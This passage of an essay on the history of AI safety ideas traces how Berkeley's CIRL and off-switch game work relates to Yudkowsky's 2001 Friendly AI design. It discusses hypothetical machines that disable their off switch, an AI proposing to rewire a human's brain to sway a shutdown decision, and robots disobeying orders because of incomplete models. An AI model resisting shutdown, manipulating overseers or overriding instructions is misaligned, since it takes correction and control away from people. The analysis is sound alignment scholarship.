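| Uncertainty is idle if the machine cannot learn | Yudkowsky, 2001 | The robot acts on its average estimate of the reward | Documented, from Ramachandran and Amir; no link found to 2001 |
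| The machine asks questions | Horvitz, 1999 | The robot asks how to make coffee, or announces a plan and waits | Possible, from work on assistants |
| The human is a strategic player | Goldman and colleagues, 1993, for teachers | The human gives up some reward now to teach the robot | Documented, from research on teaching and communication |
| Deference is weighed against human error | Yudkowsky, 2001, as error rates without payoffs | A formula sets the robot's uncertainty against the human's mistakes | Error curve documented, from IRL; evidence of a source for the trade-off absent |

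The models appear to have inherited a modest version of the outside goal and may have found an ambitious version again. In the modest version, an assistant helps with one task without being told which. The Berkeley group says that the off-switch game uses the same type of cooperative objective as the assistant that Fern and colleagues designed. In the ambitious version, a machine doesn't know any of its final goals and must learn about them. *Superintelligence* describes this version in its example of the sealed envelope, and the Berkeley group cites the book without crediting it for the idea. The group may not have needed the book, because it reached its version by noticing that a robot that copied its owner's reward function would want coffee for itself, a flaw the group considered obvious and easy to fix.

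The observation about idle uncertainty traces back to a result by Ramachandran and Amir. The CIRL paper presents its theorem about a robot that has finished learning and must act alone as an extension of that result. In the office-supplies example, suppose the human makes two staples whenever the value of a paperclip, θ, is below one third. A robot that sees two staples then spreads its belief evenly between 0 and one third, and acts as if θ were exactly one sixth. The off-switch paper later called the general result "well known" and cited nobody for it.

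The only evidence that these models inherited the idea of a machine that asks questions is that the two fields were close. The CIRL paper cites a 1999 paper by Boutilier on how several agents can coordinate, but not his 2002 paper on planning interviews with users. The group therefore knew some of his work, but the idea of a machine that asks questions was common enough by 2016 to need no particular source.

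Of the seven ideas, the strategic human has the best documented origins, and it draws little from Friendly AI. Anca Dragan, who co-wrote the CIRL paper, had already studied how to choose movements that reveal the mover's intent, and the paper cites that work as analogous to its own method. It also cites a 2012 model in which a teacher picks the situations for an expert to demonstrate, to minimize the learner's uncertainty about the reward. The teacher in such models aims to teach, whereas the human in CIRL only wants a high reward and teaches because an informed robot will provide more of it. The group presents this difference as its own contribution.

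### Two arguments fifteen years apart

The Friendly AI design and the off-switch paper are most alike in their explanations of why uncertainty about the objective matters. Both begin by conceding that it usually does not. Yudkowsky noted that the uncertainty cancels out of most choices, and the Berkeley group noted that an agent can remove it by averaging.

Both then make an exception for anything that affects what the machine can learn. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that could cut itself off from further sensory data about Friendliness, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a robot that could disable its switch.

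They also agree on what the machine's willingness depends on. Yudkowsky derived it from the AI's uncertainty about its goal and its belief that the programmers knew about Friendliness. The Berkeley group concludes that incentives to defer "stem from uncertainty about that actor's preferences", together with the assumption that the person is good at acting on those preferences. Their contrasting cases are similar too. Yudkowsky's AI sees no reason to respect a change to its goal caused by radiation, and the Berkeley robot learns nothing about its plan from a shutdown caused by lightning.

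This similarity is weaker evidence of borrowing than it seems, because both arguments apply the value of information to a machine's goal, and two people who did that separately would probably arrive at much the same steps. Shared vocabulary would be better evidence, but the off-switch paper uses none of the 2001 design's special terms, such as "supergoal" or "external reference semantics". It does use "corrigible" and "the shutdown problem", which it took from Soares and colleagues.

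The two arguments also give the AI reasons to preserve different things. Yudkowsky's AI wants to keep its keyboard connected because what it learns will help it choose a better plan. The off-switch game has only one plan, which the human can stop but not improve. In the 2001 example, the AI's plan had an 81% chance of success. Suppose that further data would raise this to 89.1%, that success is worth 1, and that failure and being off are both worth 0. The keyboard is then worth 0.081 to the AI, but an off switch is worth nothing, because stopping a plan that would fail gains nothing.

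If failure is worth −1, acting without more data averages 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62. A human who stops the plan whenever it would fail raises the average to 0.81, so the switch is now worth 0.19. The machine has a reason to value being stopped only if it believes that it could do harm as well as fail. Yudkowsky's argument about sensory data omits this condition, although his dialogue about the AI that pauses before transforming the Midwest depends on it.

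The Berkeley group stated that condition explicitly in a theorem and proved it, whereas Yudkowsky had offered a rule of thumb. They also worked out how large the incentive is and how much human error a robot should tolerate. Yudkowsky had assigned error rates to his programmers, but without payoffs he could not say when their mistakes would outweigh the benefit of listening to them.

The group adds in a footnote that a robot which knew exactly what the human wanted might still need a switch, because the human might know something the robot doesn't and see that its plan would end in disaster. The robot would then have reason to defer because of ordinary ignorance about the world, which designers of AI systems had always taken into account.

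### What the models left out

The off-switch game is precise because it leaves out much of what worried Yudkowsky in 2001. The Berkeley group notes that it omits features of real cases such as deception, physical coercion, communication and complex interactions over time. In the game, the human's decision depends only on the plan's value and a fixed tendency to make mistakes. The AI in Yudkowsky's second dialogue proposed to change the human's decision by rewiring the human's brain, but the robot in the game has no such move.

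The off-switch game also assumes that the designers have given the robot a sound set of possible objectives and a correct model of how the human's choices relate to them. Yudkowsky, by contrast, wanted his AI to recover from errors in its goals, in the structure of its goal system and in its makers' philosophy. The Berkeley group left the effects of a wrong model to future work, and Carey soon showed that a programming error could remove the robot's reason to obey. Carey described the resulting difficulties as parallel to those that Soares and colleagues had found.

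Hadfield-Menell took up part of this problem with Smitha Milli and others in 2017. In their version, a human repeatedly orders a robot to take one of ten actions, and the robot may take a different one if it thinks the human would prefer the result. When the robot knew which features of an action mattered to the human, it produced more value by using its own judgement than by always obeying. Adding features that did not matter caused little trouble, because the robot eventually learned to ignore them. But if the robot was missing features that did matter, it could disobey the first order and stay confident in its mistake.

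Suppose a robot that plans car journeys knows only about time and fuel. Its owner asks for a route that is slower and uses more fuel, because it runs along the coast. No balance between time and fuel would make that route the best, so the robot concludes that the owner has made a mistake and takes the motorway. Hadfield-Menell reports in the thesis that a robot with such an incomplete model can go on making bad choices indefinitely. In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell concluded that a robot should simply obey for a long initial period if its designers are unsure that they have identified what matters. This returns to the old concern about mistaken programmers, but the remedy depends on the designers' doubt rather than the robot's.

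CIRL also leaves out changes of mind, because it assumes that what the human wants, θ, stays the same throughout the game and that the human knows it from the start. Hadfield-Menell suggested two ways to interpret θ, and each fits only one of these assumptions. θ could be something like a moral philosopher's account of a person's welfare, which may well be constant but which people do not know at the start. It could also be how someone feels from day to day, which they may know but which changes. The first interpretation is close to the target of CEV, where people's present wishes are only a rough guide to what they would want after reflection.

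In a later model, Lawrence Chan, Hadfield-Menell and others dropped the assumption that people already know what they want. Hadfield-Menell's example is a visitor from a place without tea or coffee. If a robot sees the visitor's first choice and serves the same drink from then on, it has misunderstood, because the visitor needs to try both. The robot can help by making it easier to try them, and should treat the visitor's choices as informative only once the visitor has some experience. The model allows for people learning what they prefer, but it does not cover a person who reflects on a preference and decides to give it up, which Yudkowsky's extrapolation was supposed to handle.

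The interviewer also asked Hadfield-Menell what happens when a robot has learned everything it can from human behaviour, which is a version of Yudkowsky's argument about fully updated deference. Hadfield-Menell replied that people's preferences may drift, in which case there is always more to learn. If sound inference had removed the robot's uncertainty, the robot would arguably not need an off switch. But Hadfield-Menell also thought that building systems whose behaviour approaches that of a perfectly rational agent was probably a mistake, and expected managing goals to become as important a part of AI as achieving them.
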